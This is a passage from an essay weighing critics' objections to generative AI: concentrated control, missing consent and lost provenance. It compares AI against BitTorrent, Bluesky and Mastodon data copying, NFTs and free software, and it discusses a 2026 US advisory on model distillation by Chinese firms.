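| Changes to the service | When a model changes, costs more or disappears | The developer |

Chips and data centres are concentrated mainly because they cost so much. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the capital spending that five companies plan for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, up to $88 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in February that 21 other large American companies, including the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors, would together spend about $180 billion, less than Amazon alone.

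According to Marciniak, such a lead can grow because computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for the next data centres. So far that money hasn't been enough. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Governments also have some control over access to chips. The US government limits which chips China can buy, and it announced further limits in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report.

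More companies develop models than own giant data centres. The transparency index scored 13 developers, some of which publish their weights, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) undercounts when it says that five companies control the large general-purpose models on which others build their products. But a customer who can choose among a dozen models still has no say over what happens to any of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026 it withdrew the model again. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

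### Power that need not answer to anyone

OpenAI gave its users what they asked for, at least for a while. But philosophers in the republican tradition of political philosophy think that people can be unfree even when those with power over them behave well. Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known living defender, explains the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003). A person whose welfare depends on someone else's decision, and who has no way to challenge it, has a master, even if they are lucky enough to have a kind one. Pettit calls this condition domination.

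The usual alternative defines freedom as the absence of interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Republicanism*, describes a slave who gradually learns to keep his master in a good mood, so the master interferes with him less and less. On the usual definition the slave is becoming freer, which seems absurd. Since improving the master's character would leave him a master, republicans conclude that the remedy is to reduce his power.

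*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's test to technology companies. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. Hamilton's examples are targeted advertising and social media feeds, but the test also applies to chatbots. If a blind man uses a chatbot to read his letters, the developer can suspend his account, raise the price, or switch to a model that is worse at handwriting. The developer's terms probably allow all of this. Consumer and disability law may protect him to some extent, so the developer doesn't act with complete impunity, but a lawsuit would take years, and he would still need to read his letters in the meantime.

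Another man uses the same chatbot to write limericks. The developer has the same legal power over his account, but hardly anyone would say it dominates him. Marciniak explains the difference with four conditions that make private power most dangerous: the service matters to people's economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people cannot get those decisions properly reviewed. All four may hold for the blind man, but the first does not hold for the limerick writer.

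Domination can also affect people who have never used the product. Stability AI stopped its image generator from responding to Greg Rutkowski's name after he objected, but it could have refused, and he had no vote in the decision or means of appealing it. A less famous artist might not have received a reply. Republican theorists would say that the company did Rutkowski a favour without giving him any control over how it used his name.

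Accounts differ on what would count as control. On one account, power stops being arbitrary when known rules reliably constrain it. A developer could go some way towards this by promising independent appeals against suspensions and a year's notice before it retires a model, provided it couldn't drop the promises when they became inconvenient. On the other account, the people affected must control the power themselves. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob has power over her, but on her terms. Codeberg's members are in a somewhat similar position to Andrea when they vote on AI policy, but no major developer gives its users that much say.

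### Rivals, wide use and correction

Defenders of the industry point out that developers compete, so if one treats the blind man badly, he can try another. Republican theorists accept part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that markets need not involve domination and that well-ordered ones may reduce it. The argument is stronger for casual users than for a hospital that has fitted its records, security and staff training around one supplier.

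Competition does not help illustrators whose drawings were used to train the models, because developers compete for customers, and few customers will leave over how a company got its images. Competition may even hurt illustrators, because a developer that asks permission spends time and money that its competitors save.

Another reply is that hundreds of millions of people use these services, many of them for free, so the benefits are widely spread. This is true and important, and republicans generally accept that freedom from domination is one good among several. A free chatbot may do more for a poor student than a vote on its policies would. But using a service doesn't give people control over it. In 1769 Joseph Priestley wrote that Britain's American colonists were in a state of servitude even though Parliament took little from them, because a Parliament that could take one penny could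 also take their last. Similarly, the company that gives the student a free account can start charging for it next month.

A better defence of central control is that the operator can correct faults and answer for misuse. It can repair a dangerous flaw for everyone overnight and block a customer who is running a fraud. People can also sue it. Bartz and the other authors obtained their settlement because they could identify one company that had taken their books and could afford to pay. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that spreading powerful capabilities widely raises doubts about whether anyone can monitor them. It adds that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold someone to account.

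However, being able to correct a fault doesn't oblige the operator to do so, and the operator decides what counts as a fault. Anthropic paid because it faced a court. So this reply works only as far as courts, regulators or users can compel the operator to act. A closed model under a strict regulator with real powers is still centralised, but its operator dominates users much less than it would without the regulator. A republican critic therefore needs to show that control is unaccountable as well as centralised.

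### Whether the technology needs a central authority

Better rules might satisfy a republican, but not someone who thinks that generative AI favours central authority by its nature. The classic source for this kind of argument is the political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which holds that machines and systems can embody forms of power and authority.

Winner describes two ways in which this can happen. Sometimes a particular design settles an issue within a community. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. Only large growers could afford one, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. This did not require anyone to plot against small farmers. In other cases the technology itself is political, because it appears to require, or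 to be strongly compatible with, a particular kind of political relationship. Winner reports the environmentalist Denis Hayes's view that nuclear power must push a society towards authoritarianism, while dispersed solar power is more compatible with equality and freedom.

Generative AI as a whole does not require central authority. Someone has to coordinate the chips that train a leading model, but a public laboratory or a group of universities could do this. Running a finished model takes far less coordination. AI Horde's volunteers run models on their own graphics cards, and open-weight models work on any suitable hardware, though they trail the best closed models.

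The claim that generative AI is strongly compatible with central authority is more plausible. High fixed costs favour companies that are already large, and keeping the weights on a server lets a company charge for every use and stop customers from making copies. Keeping them there is a commercial choice that the mathematics does not require. Generative AI resembles the tomato harvester more than the nuclear plant, since it shifts power towards large companies but can be designed in other ways.

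Hayes's solar panels also turned out to be less decentralised than he hoped. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of making them. A technology can therefore be dispersed in use while its production is concentrated, as with open-weight models. This concentration matters less if owners no longer need the maker after delivery. A solar panel keeps working if its factory closes, and a downloaded model keeps working without its developer, although its knowledge of the world becomes outdated.

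The nuclear comparison creates a problem for critics who also think AI is dangerous. Nuclear plants need guards and secrecy partly because people could misuse their materials. If advanced models are dangerous in a similar way, someone must guard the weights. Hayes saw this as a reason to reject nuclear power, but an AI developer can use the same reasoning to justify keeping its models closed. A critic who wants dangerous models guarded can hardly object to central control as such. They have to argue either that the wrong people control the models or that nobody should build them.

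### Bowman's power argument

William J. Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and an anarchist, blames the industry and not the technology. Bowman, in *Against Vibes Part 2*, an essay from March 2026, goes through the usual objections to using generative models and rejects most of them. He finds the complaint about intellectual property especially odd when it comes from people who get their own films from pirate sites. In his view copyright gives one person a monopoly for far too long and does significant harm itself. (He also claims that downloading copyrighted material isn't a violation, which is hard to square with Judge Alsup's ruling on Anthropic's pirated library.)

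Bowman accepts only one objection, which he calls the power argument, that the AI industry is accumulating power at other people's expense and using it to harm them. It takes scarce water for data centres, puts chatbots where people wanted search results or customer service, and replaces skilled workers with machines whose output is worse. Companies do these things, and they wouldn't stop if one person closed an account. He concludes that people have a duty to deny the industry power, but no general duty to avoid generative models.

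His reasoning from the industry to the user has three premises.

1. An action that causes harm is wrong, however small the harm.
2. Giving the industry power causes harm.
3. Merely using a model, or even paying for it, does not give the industry power.

It follows that using a model isn't wrong for this reason, though a particular use may be wrong for other reasons. Bowman supports the third premise by observing that investors and lenders, not customers, keep the industry going. He thinks most subscriptions cost companies more than they bring in, so a boycott might even save them money. He says the industry would have as much power as before even if everyone on earth joined one.

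The figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports give him some support, since four of the five big spenders are spending more than they earn. But investors provide the money because they expect customers to repay it, and their best evidence for this is today's users. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel and partly because of worries about AI spending. Investors that nervous would surely notice if everybody stopped using the products. Much of the money also comes from older businesses. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in its latest financial year, so an office that boycotts chatbots but pays for Microsoft's other software may be funding more AI than a student with a cheap chatbot subscription.

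Bowman could retreat to the weaker claim that one person's use makes no difference. Shelly Kagan's "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) gives a standard answer to such claims. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, most purchases change nothing, but about one in 25 triggers a new order, so each customer has a small chance of causing a large effect. Similarly, one new user in a million might lead a company to build another data centre. Mark Budolfson has objected that real supply chains have so much slack that the chance may be far smaller than this arithmetic implies. That is probably true of data centres, which companies plan years ahead from uncertain forecasts. But even a tiny chance of harm is a problem for Bowman, because he refuses to weigh harms against benefits.

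Bowman partly concedes the point in a note at the end of the essay, where he calls the argument that mere use may supply data for companies to show investors "pretty compelling". Combined with his first premise, this argument nearly reverses his conclusion, because it makes using a company's model wrong for almost anyone who has an alternative. Free users count in the statistics too, so this includes Bowman himself, who uses professional models that he can access for free and enjoys the thought that this costs the companies money.

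Bowman holds people responsible only for harms they can reasonably foresee, and he doesn't blame anyone who has no real choice, such as an employee whose manager insists on the tool. A less strict moralist could more easily answer that a useful task can outweigh a tiny contribution to a company's power. Either way, Bowman's conclusion is strongest for a model that someone runs on their own computer, because it sends the developer neither money nor usage data. He has no qualms about such models, although he found the ones he tried little better than toys.

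His position is at least consistent about piracy. He asks who would be harmed if he pirated all the *Fast and Furious* films, and the studio gains no power over him if he does. Someone who shares his view can defend file sharing and oppose the AI industry without believing that either is theft. But they would have no objection to a hobbyist training a model at home on the illustrator's drawings, unless it harmed her in some other way.

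### The distillation dispute

In autumn 2026, some of the companies that had trained on other people's work without asking were at the centre of a dispute about who may train on their models' output. Training a model on the output of a more capable one is called distillation. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained one of Alibaba's models further on these examples. A developer can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it indefinitely, though distillation can't reproduce everything the stronger model does. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission.

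On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks and hide who they were, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlights the agencies' claim that the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost is misleading because it leaves out the distilled data.

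China rejected the accusation the next day. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the specific reports. Chinese officials had taken a different position in private. An American official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

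The American agencies also call distillation a legitimate technique, and AsiaOne states that it isn't illegal. The agencies object to breaking terms of use, evading blocks and taking capabilities that the developers wanted to keep. The American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

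In both scraping and distillation, a company collects someone else's output in bulk, often against their stated wishes, and trains a product that may compete with them. Defenders of AI companies often say that a model that trains on drawings is only learning. If so, a model that trains on a chatbot's answers is only learning too. Ronacher's complaint about Anthropic relies on this similarity.

The main difference in the developers' favour is that distillers agreed to terms when they opened their accounts, whereas a crawler usually visits a public page without agreeing to anything. If the accusation is true, the distillers also lied about who they were. Breaking an agreement and lying can be wrong even when the learning is harmless. But many websites had terms too, and Lee and colleagues found that these often prohibited scraping. A developer that relies on its own terms has to explain why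 the websites' terms mattered less.

Other differences favour the distillers. They paid something for their access, while the illustrator received nothing for her drawings. Her claim to those drawings is also stronger than a developer's claim to a chatbot's answers, because OpenAI's terms assign the output to the user and American law grants no copyright in text that no human wrote. The losses from distillation fall on companies with billions to spend, not on people who live from commission to commission. But the distillers aren't underdogs either, since Alibaba is one of China's largest companies.

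Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models too. A company that publishes its weights under an open licence has invited others to build on them, so this doesn't make the two sides equally guilty.

An AI developer can consistently hold that anyone may learn from public material and that everyone must keep their promises. But this position favours those who can make others agree to terms. A chatbot's owner can require every visitor to accept its terms, whereas an illustrator would lose most of her audience if she required an account to see her drawings. The developer can also monitor and ban its customers, and three government agencies advise it on how to catch offenders. The illustrator has only her site's robots.txt file for asking crawlers to stay away, and she may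 not be able to edit it. Critics of AI also need to be consistent. Someone who thinks that any use without consent wrongs the maker should also condemn distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Someone who objects only to concentrated power may welcome distillation if it helps smaller developers.

The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the data less useful. A company could then give worse answers to a customer it wrongly suspects, without telling her. Hamilton quotes Pettit as writing that freedom requires open doors, and also requires that no doorkeeper has the power to shut a door, "or jam it, or conceal it", with almost no penalty.

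## Decentralised technologies judged by the same three tests

The argument's fourth premise is that decentralised technologies lack the features that critics dislike in generative AI. The pirated *Lord of the Rings* rules out the strong version of this premise, so only the cautious version is worth testing, that no decentralised technology combines missing consent, missing provenance and central control. The test must consider how people use these systems as well as how their designers meant them to work.

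### How BitTorrent spreads a film

A person who wants to share a film over BitTorrent first makes a torrent file, which contains none of the film. According to *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008), the torrent file holds a suggested name and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, for each piece of the film. It also usually gives the address of a server called a tracker.

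A downloader's program gets a list from the tracker of the internet addresses of others sharing the film. It requests pieces from those computers, generally in random order, so that different people soon hold different pieces. When a piece arrives, the program checks it against the hash and then offers it to everyone else. It uploads to the four computers that are sending it data fastest, and updates this selection every ten seconds. One upload slot goes to a different computer every 30 seconds regardless of speed, which gives newcomers with no pieces to offer a chance to start.

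The tracker only helps people's programs find each other and never stores or sends the film. A later extension lets the programs do this without a tracker, so sharing can continue after the tracker and the first uploader have gone offline.

File sharing doesn't require the film-makers' agreement, and for recent commercial films they have almost never given it. File sharing therefore fails the consent test about as clearly as scraping does.

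Credit usually survives, since people search for films by title and the credits are part of the file, but this depends on custom. In Cohen's specification, the name in a torrent file is "purely advisory", and a matching hash proves only that the downloader has the same data as whoever made the torrent. "Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven?" (2010), by Rubén Cuevas and colleagues, examined more than 55,000 torrents on two large sites and found that anti-piracy agencies and malware distributors had posted many fakes.

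The same study found that a small fraction of publishers supplied about two-thirds of the files and accounted for three-quarters of the downloads. Many of them were businesses that made money from it, so this was not simply neighbours sharing with neighbours. Those figures are old, but money is still involved. Anna's Archive offers AI companies fast access to its files in return for large donations. Even so, none of these suppliers can set the terms for everyone else. Anna's Archive publishes its collection as torrents, so other people could rebuild the library if its operators closed it or began to charge readers.

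### Whether downloading wrongs anyone

Carnegie Council's *Is Downloading Really Stealing?* (2015) compares downloading to trespassing on land rather than to ordinary theft, since the studio still has its film. It still considers downloading harmful, because people who pay for films subsidise those who don't, and creators who can't profit have less reason to make anything. The essay concludes that people should respect intellectual property unless doing so is too great a burden. That exception covers a patient who can't afford a patented medicine, but not a fan of *Game of Thrones*.

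The comparison with trespass makes consent more important than money, because a trespasser who damages nothing still needed permission. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) applies this to writers who expect no income. A scholar may want only a defined group of colleagues to read an essay, and a stranger who makes it available to millions overrides her choice. The anarchist on Lemmy, who shares books freely, would have to explain why overriding that choice doesn't matter.

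One reply is that libraries don't ask authors for consent either. Forcehimes, in *A Defence of Stealing E-Books*, argues that every argument for public libraries also supports downloading books, and that every argument against downloading also counts against libraries. Karjiker answers that the two differ enormously in scale, because libraries do little damage to the market for books and downloading does a lot. *The Bigger Picture* (2019), a commentary on their exchange, argues that this answer is parochial.

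Karjiker is right about scale where good libraries exist. A library buys its copies and lends each printed one to a single reader at a time, so a popular book leads to more sales. In Britain and some other countries, authors also receive a small payment for each loan. But many readers have no such library. When the shadow library LibGen went offline in August 2024, someone wrote on Facebook that if it stayed down they would need a new career or a job in the global north. *In the Shadows* (Miotto and Bhakuni, 2026) uses the remark to show how much some researchers depend on these sites.

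Unauthorised downloading is easiest to defend for academic papers. Journals rarely pay authors, who usually want readers, and the objection comes from publishers that own the rights. Lawson (2017), in *Access, ethics and piracy*, notes that some people regard using Sci-Hub, a pirate site for research papers, as justified civil disobedience. That description fits Alexandra Elbakyan, who runs the site under her own name and whom an American court ordered to pay the publisher Elsevier $15 million. It fits her anonymous users less well, because civil disobedience is normally public, and it hardly fits people who watch pirated blockbusters.

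Many file sharers say instead that personal use differs from commercial use. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, supports them with a historical argument in *Freedom—or Copyright?*. He describes copyright as an industrial regulation from the age of the printing press. It required publishers to get the author's permission but barely restricted readers, since they had no presses. Once computers let readers make copies, the same law began to restrict the public it was supposed to serve. Stallman would legalise all noncommercial copying and sharing of published works. Artists would live on donations or on a tax distributed according to the cube root of their popularity, so a star with a thousand times another artist's audience would receive ten times as much.

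This is probably the neatest way to defend the downloader while condemning Meta's use of a shadow library. But profit is a poor measure of harm. Stallman believes that sharing raises the sales of most works and lowers them only for big hits. "Estimating Displacement Rates of Copyrighted Content in the EU" (2015), a study commissioned by the European Commission, partly supports this. It found no robust evidence that piracy displaced sales in general, though that doesn't prove there was no displacement. For recent top films, however, it estimated that every ten illegal viewings replaced four legal ones. A fan who gives away a new blockbuster may therefore cost its makers more than a trader who sells copies of a forgotten film.

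The distinction between commercial and non-commercial use also fails to separate file sharing from generative AI, since a torrent site can sell advertising and a hobbyist can train a model at home and give it away. The distinction does support the claim that whoever earns money from a work owes some of it to the author. But that payment would not help the scholar who wanted a small audience.

### Copying posts from open networks

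Bluesky looks like the old Twitter, but its users keep their posts on separate personal data servers, which they can choose or run themselves. A relay gathers the posts into one public stream, known as the firehose, that anyone can use to build an app. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that users can therefore change servers or apps without losing their identity or posts.

The same stream makes bulk copying easy, because a program can connect to it and save everything it carries. *A Blue Start* (2025), a dataset of who follows whom on Bluesky, used only data that anyone can read without an account. For *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), researchers got a list of 25.3 million accounts by querying the main relay. Bluesky lets people hide their profiles from visitors who haven't logged in, but the notice beside that setting, reproduced in *Bluesky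 Firehose Explained* (wiert.me, 2026), warns that other apps may not respect it.

*Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* points out that collecting all of Mastodon's posts is much harder because it has thousands of servers and no central point of access. Servers still copy individual posts to each other, however. *Protecting artists on the fediverse* considers what would happen if Cara, a network for artists that refuses AI-generated portfolios, joined the fediverse, the wider federation that includes Mastodon. If the illustrator posted a drawing on Cara, the site could use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. But her followers' servers would each receive a copy, and their operators might not have made the same request.

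On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, uploaded a dataset of one million Bluesky posts for machine-learning research. The dataset identified the author of each post. Hundreds of people protested, and Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* records death threats among the replies. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reports that van Strien removed the dataset the next day and apologised for violating principles of transparency and consent.

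The deletion achieved little. According to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, other people soon published datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, some of them to annoy the protesters. The creator of the largest advised people not to post if they didn't want to be recorded.

This dispute involved no closed model, and no company owned the result. Van Strien had made the dataset available to everyone and people still objected, so their complaint about consent can't really have been about ownership. Decentralisation didn't help them either. Moving to a different server would have left their posts in the same public stream, and Bluesky couldn't stop the larger copies without closing the stream to everyone.

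Bluesky's users had more warning than the illustrator did in 2015, because Bluesky told them the network was public. But warning people that something may happen isn't the same as asking their permission, so the warning didn't amount to consent.

People may not have objected to the copying alone, either. Earlier in 2024, researchers had released 235 million Bluesky posts for a study of disinformation. They had anonymised the posts and explained how users could have their data excluded, which 404 Media contrasts with the later datasets. Fewer people may also have heard about that release. Academics have since taken similar precautions without asking users first. *BluePrint* (2025), a Bluesky dataset for training and testing language models, acknowledges that users did not explicitly consent and offers them a removal form. Ethics boards at two universities waived consent for *A Blue Start*,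 whose paper says that contacting everyone would arguably have put their privacy at greater risk than collecting public data did.

### A preference that nobody has to respect

In March 2025 the company behind Bluesky proposed a way for users to state what outsiders may do with their posts. Fediverse Report, a newsletter about open social networks, lists four categories of use: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archives, and bridges to other networks. Users could allow or refuse each one for their whole account. Like robots.txt, the setting would be a request that software can read but nobody can enforce.

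Choosing the default was the hard part, because most people never change it. If the company chose "refuse" or "allow", it would be deciding for everyone on the network, including people who use other companies' apps. It proposed "undefined" instead, which avoids using central power that way by leaving the decision to whoever wants the data. Fediverse Report expects those organisations to put their own interests first. The technology writer Molly White supports the idea but also notes that it relies on the goodwill of scrapers, some of which have already ignored robots.txt.

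According to a comment on *Add community.lexicon.preference.ai lexicon* by ngerakines (2026), the proposal had stalled inside the company by April 2026. Volunteers had by then written a more detailed version, which separates training from three other uses, so a user could let a chatbot look up her posts but refuse to let anyone train on them. She could also make an exception for a named organisation. One reviewer pointed out that the settings belong to an account. If somebody else reposts the illustrator's drawing, that person's account has no authority to give or refuse permission for it.

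### The bridge between Mastodon and Bluesky

Bridgy Fed copies posts between Bluesky and the fediverse so that people on one network can follow accounts on the other. In early 2024, its developer, Ryan Barrett, described plans for an opt-out bridge, which would make any public Mastodon account available to Bluesky users unless its owner refused.

The proposal to bridge Mastodon and Bluesky caused an uproar, although nobody was training a model or selling anything. Its supporters could point out that Mastodon servers already exchange posts with any server they haven't blocked, so the bridge would only add one more. Its critics saw the fediverse as more of a refuge. The blog wrecka.ge explains that gay and transgender people, sex workers, anarchists and others settled there early, and that its small size and poor search tools gave them some protection. A bridge would mirror each account on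 the other network, where the owner couldn't control which replies appeared.

Barrett changed the plan so that the first time a Bluesky user tried to follow someone on the fediverse, the program would message that person and treat a "no" or no answer as refusal. In *Bridgy Fed status update*, Barrett, posting as snarfed, still saw a tension between a network that connects servers by default and a culture that expects people to opt in. The new rule also dramatically reduced how many people used the bridge, according to wrecka.ge. Fediverse Report adds that since 2025 a server's operator has been able to opt in for all its users, which lets communities differ but means that some individuals again have the choice made for them.

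The quarrel reflected an unwritten rule that many people on the fediverse follow, which is to accept an opt-out for anything that resembles another server but demand an opt-in for anything that resembles a crawler. Fediverse Report observes that nobody can draw the line between the two consistently. Written refusals don't always work either. When two sites that count fediverse users ignored robots.txt, the main server of GoToSocial, a small alternative to Mastodon, began sending them random numbers.

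Barrett's critics won without a vote or any other formal say. According to wrecka.ge, people mob developers because they know of no other way to be heard. Greg Rutkowski also had no formal say when he asked Stability AI to stop its generator from responding to prompts that used his name. But if Barrett's critics had lost, users and server operators could still have blocked the bridge, whereas Rutkowski couldn't block the generator.

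### Blockchains and tokens of other people's art

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is an entry on a blockchain that records who owns a particular item. For digital art, the entry usually links to a picture stored elsewhere, and buying the token rarely transfers the copyright. Anyone can create a token for any picture, including somebody else's.

Many people have sold NFTs of other people's art without the artists' permission. Qing Han, a popular illustrator known as Qinni, died of cancer in 2020, and the following year strangers sold NFTs of her work. DeviantArt began scanning blockchains for copies of its members' pictures and sent tens of thousands of alerts within months. In January 2022 OpenSea, then the largest NFT marketplace, said that more than 80 percent of the items made with its free creation tool were plagiarised works, fake collections or spam.

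These sales violate consent more plainly than training does, since the seller offers the artist's own picture and often poses as its author. A blockchain lists every sale of a token in order, and a forger can't alter the list, but the first entry shows only which account created the token. It doesn't show whether the account's owner had a right to the picture, so the record of sales can be accurate even when the token is fraudulent.

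The record is also nearly impossible to erase. An artist can ask a marketplace to remove a listing, but the token remains on the blockchain. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, advised in draft guidelines of April 2025 against storing personal data on a blockchain where that would conflict with data-protection principles. The illustrator faces a similar difficulty with a trained model, since withdrawing consent does not remove the token or the model.

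In practice, her best remedy comes from a central company. In "My First Impressions of Web3" (2022), Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, described making a token whose picture changed depending on where people viewed it. After OpenSea removed the listing, the token also disappeared from his digital wallet, though it was still on the blockchain. The wallet relied on OpenSea's data to show what he owned. An artist can benefit from this dependence when she needs a fake hidden, even though it is bad for anyone who hoped to escape gatekeepers.

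Control has also become concentrated at a lower level, in Bitcoin mining. Miners compete to add the next block of payments to the record, and most join pools whose operators usually choose which payments to include. A developer known as 0xB10C calculated in "Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025" that six pools mined more than 95 percent of blocks. Anyone who controlled over half of the mining power could exclude payments and reverse recent ones.

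Ethereum gives this job to people who lock up, or "stake", its currency as a deposit. In March 2025 the American exchange Coinbase disclosed that it ran 11.4 percent of the stake, and Lido, a service that stakes for its customers through dozens of operators, handled roughly another quarter that year. A group with more than a third of the stake could stop the network from finalising new blocks.

These shares overstate any one company's control, because a pool doesn't own most of its members' machines. When a pool called GHash.io approached half of Bitcoin's mining power in 2014, miners left it. Ethereum faced a harder case in August 2022, when the American government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. Intermediaries that refused Tornado Cash transactions soon handled most new blocks. Other participants still accepted the transactions, so they went through,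 but more slowly. A customer banned by OpenAI has no comparable minority of operators offering the same closed model.

### Free software and permission given in advance

Free software does much better on consent, because its licences set out in advance what strangers may do. The copyright page of Stallman (2015), *Free Software, Free Society*, similarly allows anyone to reproduce the whole book word for word as long as the notice stays in place, but requires the Free Software Foundation's approval for translations.

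That consent is informed and has a definite scope, but the author can't easily withdraw it. In March 2016, after a dispute over a name, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed his packages from npm, the main collection of JavaScript code. Thousands of projects stopped building without one of them, an eleven-line package called left-pad. The company that ran npm restored it against his wishes, as his licence allowed. Koçulu had lost control of the code by agreeing to share it, but few programmers would say the company stole it.

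Provenance is usually well documented too. Most projects use Git, a program that records who contributed each line, and nearly all common licences require anyone who passes on the code to keep the copyright notice.

Programmers who object to code models say that developers relied on the permission in open-source licences but ignored the conditions. The MIT licence, one of the most permissive, requires only that its copyright and licence notice accompany any substantial portion of the code, but a model can reproduce a routine without the notice. It can also reproduce copyleft code without meeting the requirement to share. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over this. In 2024 the judge dismissed their claim about missing copyright notices because they hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but he allowed their claim for breach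 of licence to proceed.

Developers can reply that the GPL's conditions don't apply to training. The second of the four freedoms in Stallman's definition of free software is to study and change the source code, according to a copy of his 2009 talk on the GNUnet site. Version 3 of the GPL lets people make and run private copies, and its conditions apply only when they pass the program to others. On this reading, a company that trains on GPL code is studying it in private, and the conditions apply only to the rare output that repeats a substantial piece of someone's program.

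This reply works for training but doesn't settle whether the model's outputs are acceptable. A developer who relies on the licence as consent has to honour its terms whenever the model outputs copied code. The developer can disregard those terms by arguing that learning from code never needed permission, but then can't also cite the licence as proof that programmers agreed.

A model may also rewrite a copyleft library so thoroughly that no line matches. Copyleft has never forbidden people to write their own version of a program, and the free-software movement itself began by rewriting Unix, a proprietary operating system, piece by piece. But Stallman's project told its volunteers not to consult the Unix source code, so that nobody could accuse them of copying it. A model trained on the original library has done what those volunteers avoided. Programmers who complain of "license laundering"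 are therefore asking AI developers to meet a standard that their own movement once followed.

### Which differences remain

The scores depend on which use of each technology one has in mind. The table takes the uses in the disputes above.

| Technology | Consent | Provenance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitTorrent, for recent films | Absent | Usually survives, by custom | Nobody sets the terms, though a few publishers supply most files |
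| Mastodon | Given for exchange between servers, disputed beyond that | Good until someone copies posts elsewhere | Each server's operator |
| Bluesky | Given for public display, disputed beyond that | Good until someone copies posts elsewhere | Open by design, but largely one company's infrastructure |
| Tokens of artists' work | Often absent | Exact about sales, unreliable about authorship | Shared by design, with a few powerful pools, stakers and marketplaces |
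| Free software | Given in advance, on conditions | Good | The maintainers, but anyone may copy the code and leave |

A token of a stolen drawing on a dominant marketplace comes close to having all three faults, so even the cautious version of premise 4 isn't a safe generalisation. Critics who treat respect for consent as a mark of decentralised technology are assuming it. File sharing ignores consent, and the fediverse's strict customs come from its users, since the software would permit much less scrupulous behaviour. It is also an assumption that decentralised technologies are free of profit and powerful intermediaries.

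The most durable difference is control. Users of BitTorrent or free software can keep their copies and go on using them without the supplier, and server operators can refuse a bridge to another network. Users of a closed model can do neither. But the copies that protect users from an owner also prevent authors from withdrawing their work, as people whose posts were in the Bluesky datasets found.

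The difference in provenance is also real, but decentralisation doesn't cause it. A pirated novel carries its author's name because the whole book is copied. When AI Horde's volunteers generate a picture on their own graphics cards, no company controls the machines, but the picture still comes without the names of the artists whose work was used to train the model.

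## Open models and decentralised training

Centralised control is an objection to generative AI itself only if the technology has to be closed and centrally run. Otherwise, it is an objection to certain companies' choices, and developers could answer it by opening their models. Some defenders of AI think opening the models would also answer the complaint about consent, because the public would get back what developers took from it.

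### What a recipient can do

"Open" is an imprecise term. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* points out that developers can disclose, withhold or license each part of a model separately. The clearest test of openness is what a recipient can do with the model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | Only through the developer's service | Yes, on suitable hardware | Yes, on suitable hardware |
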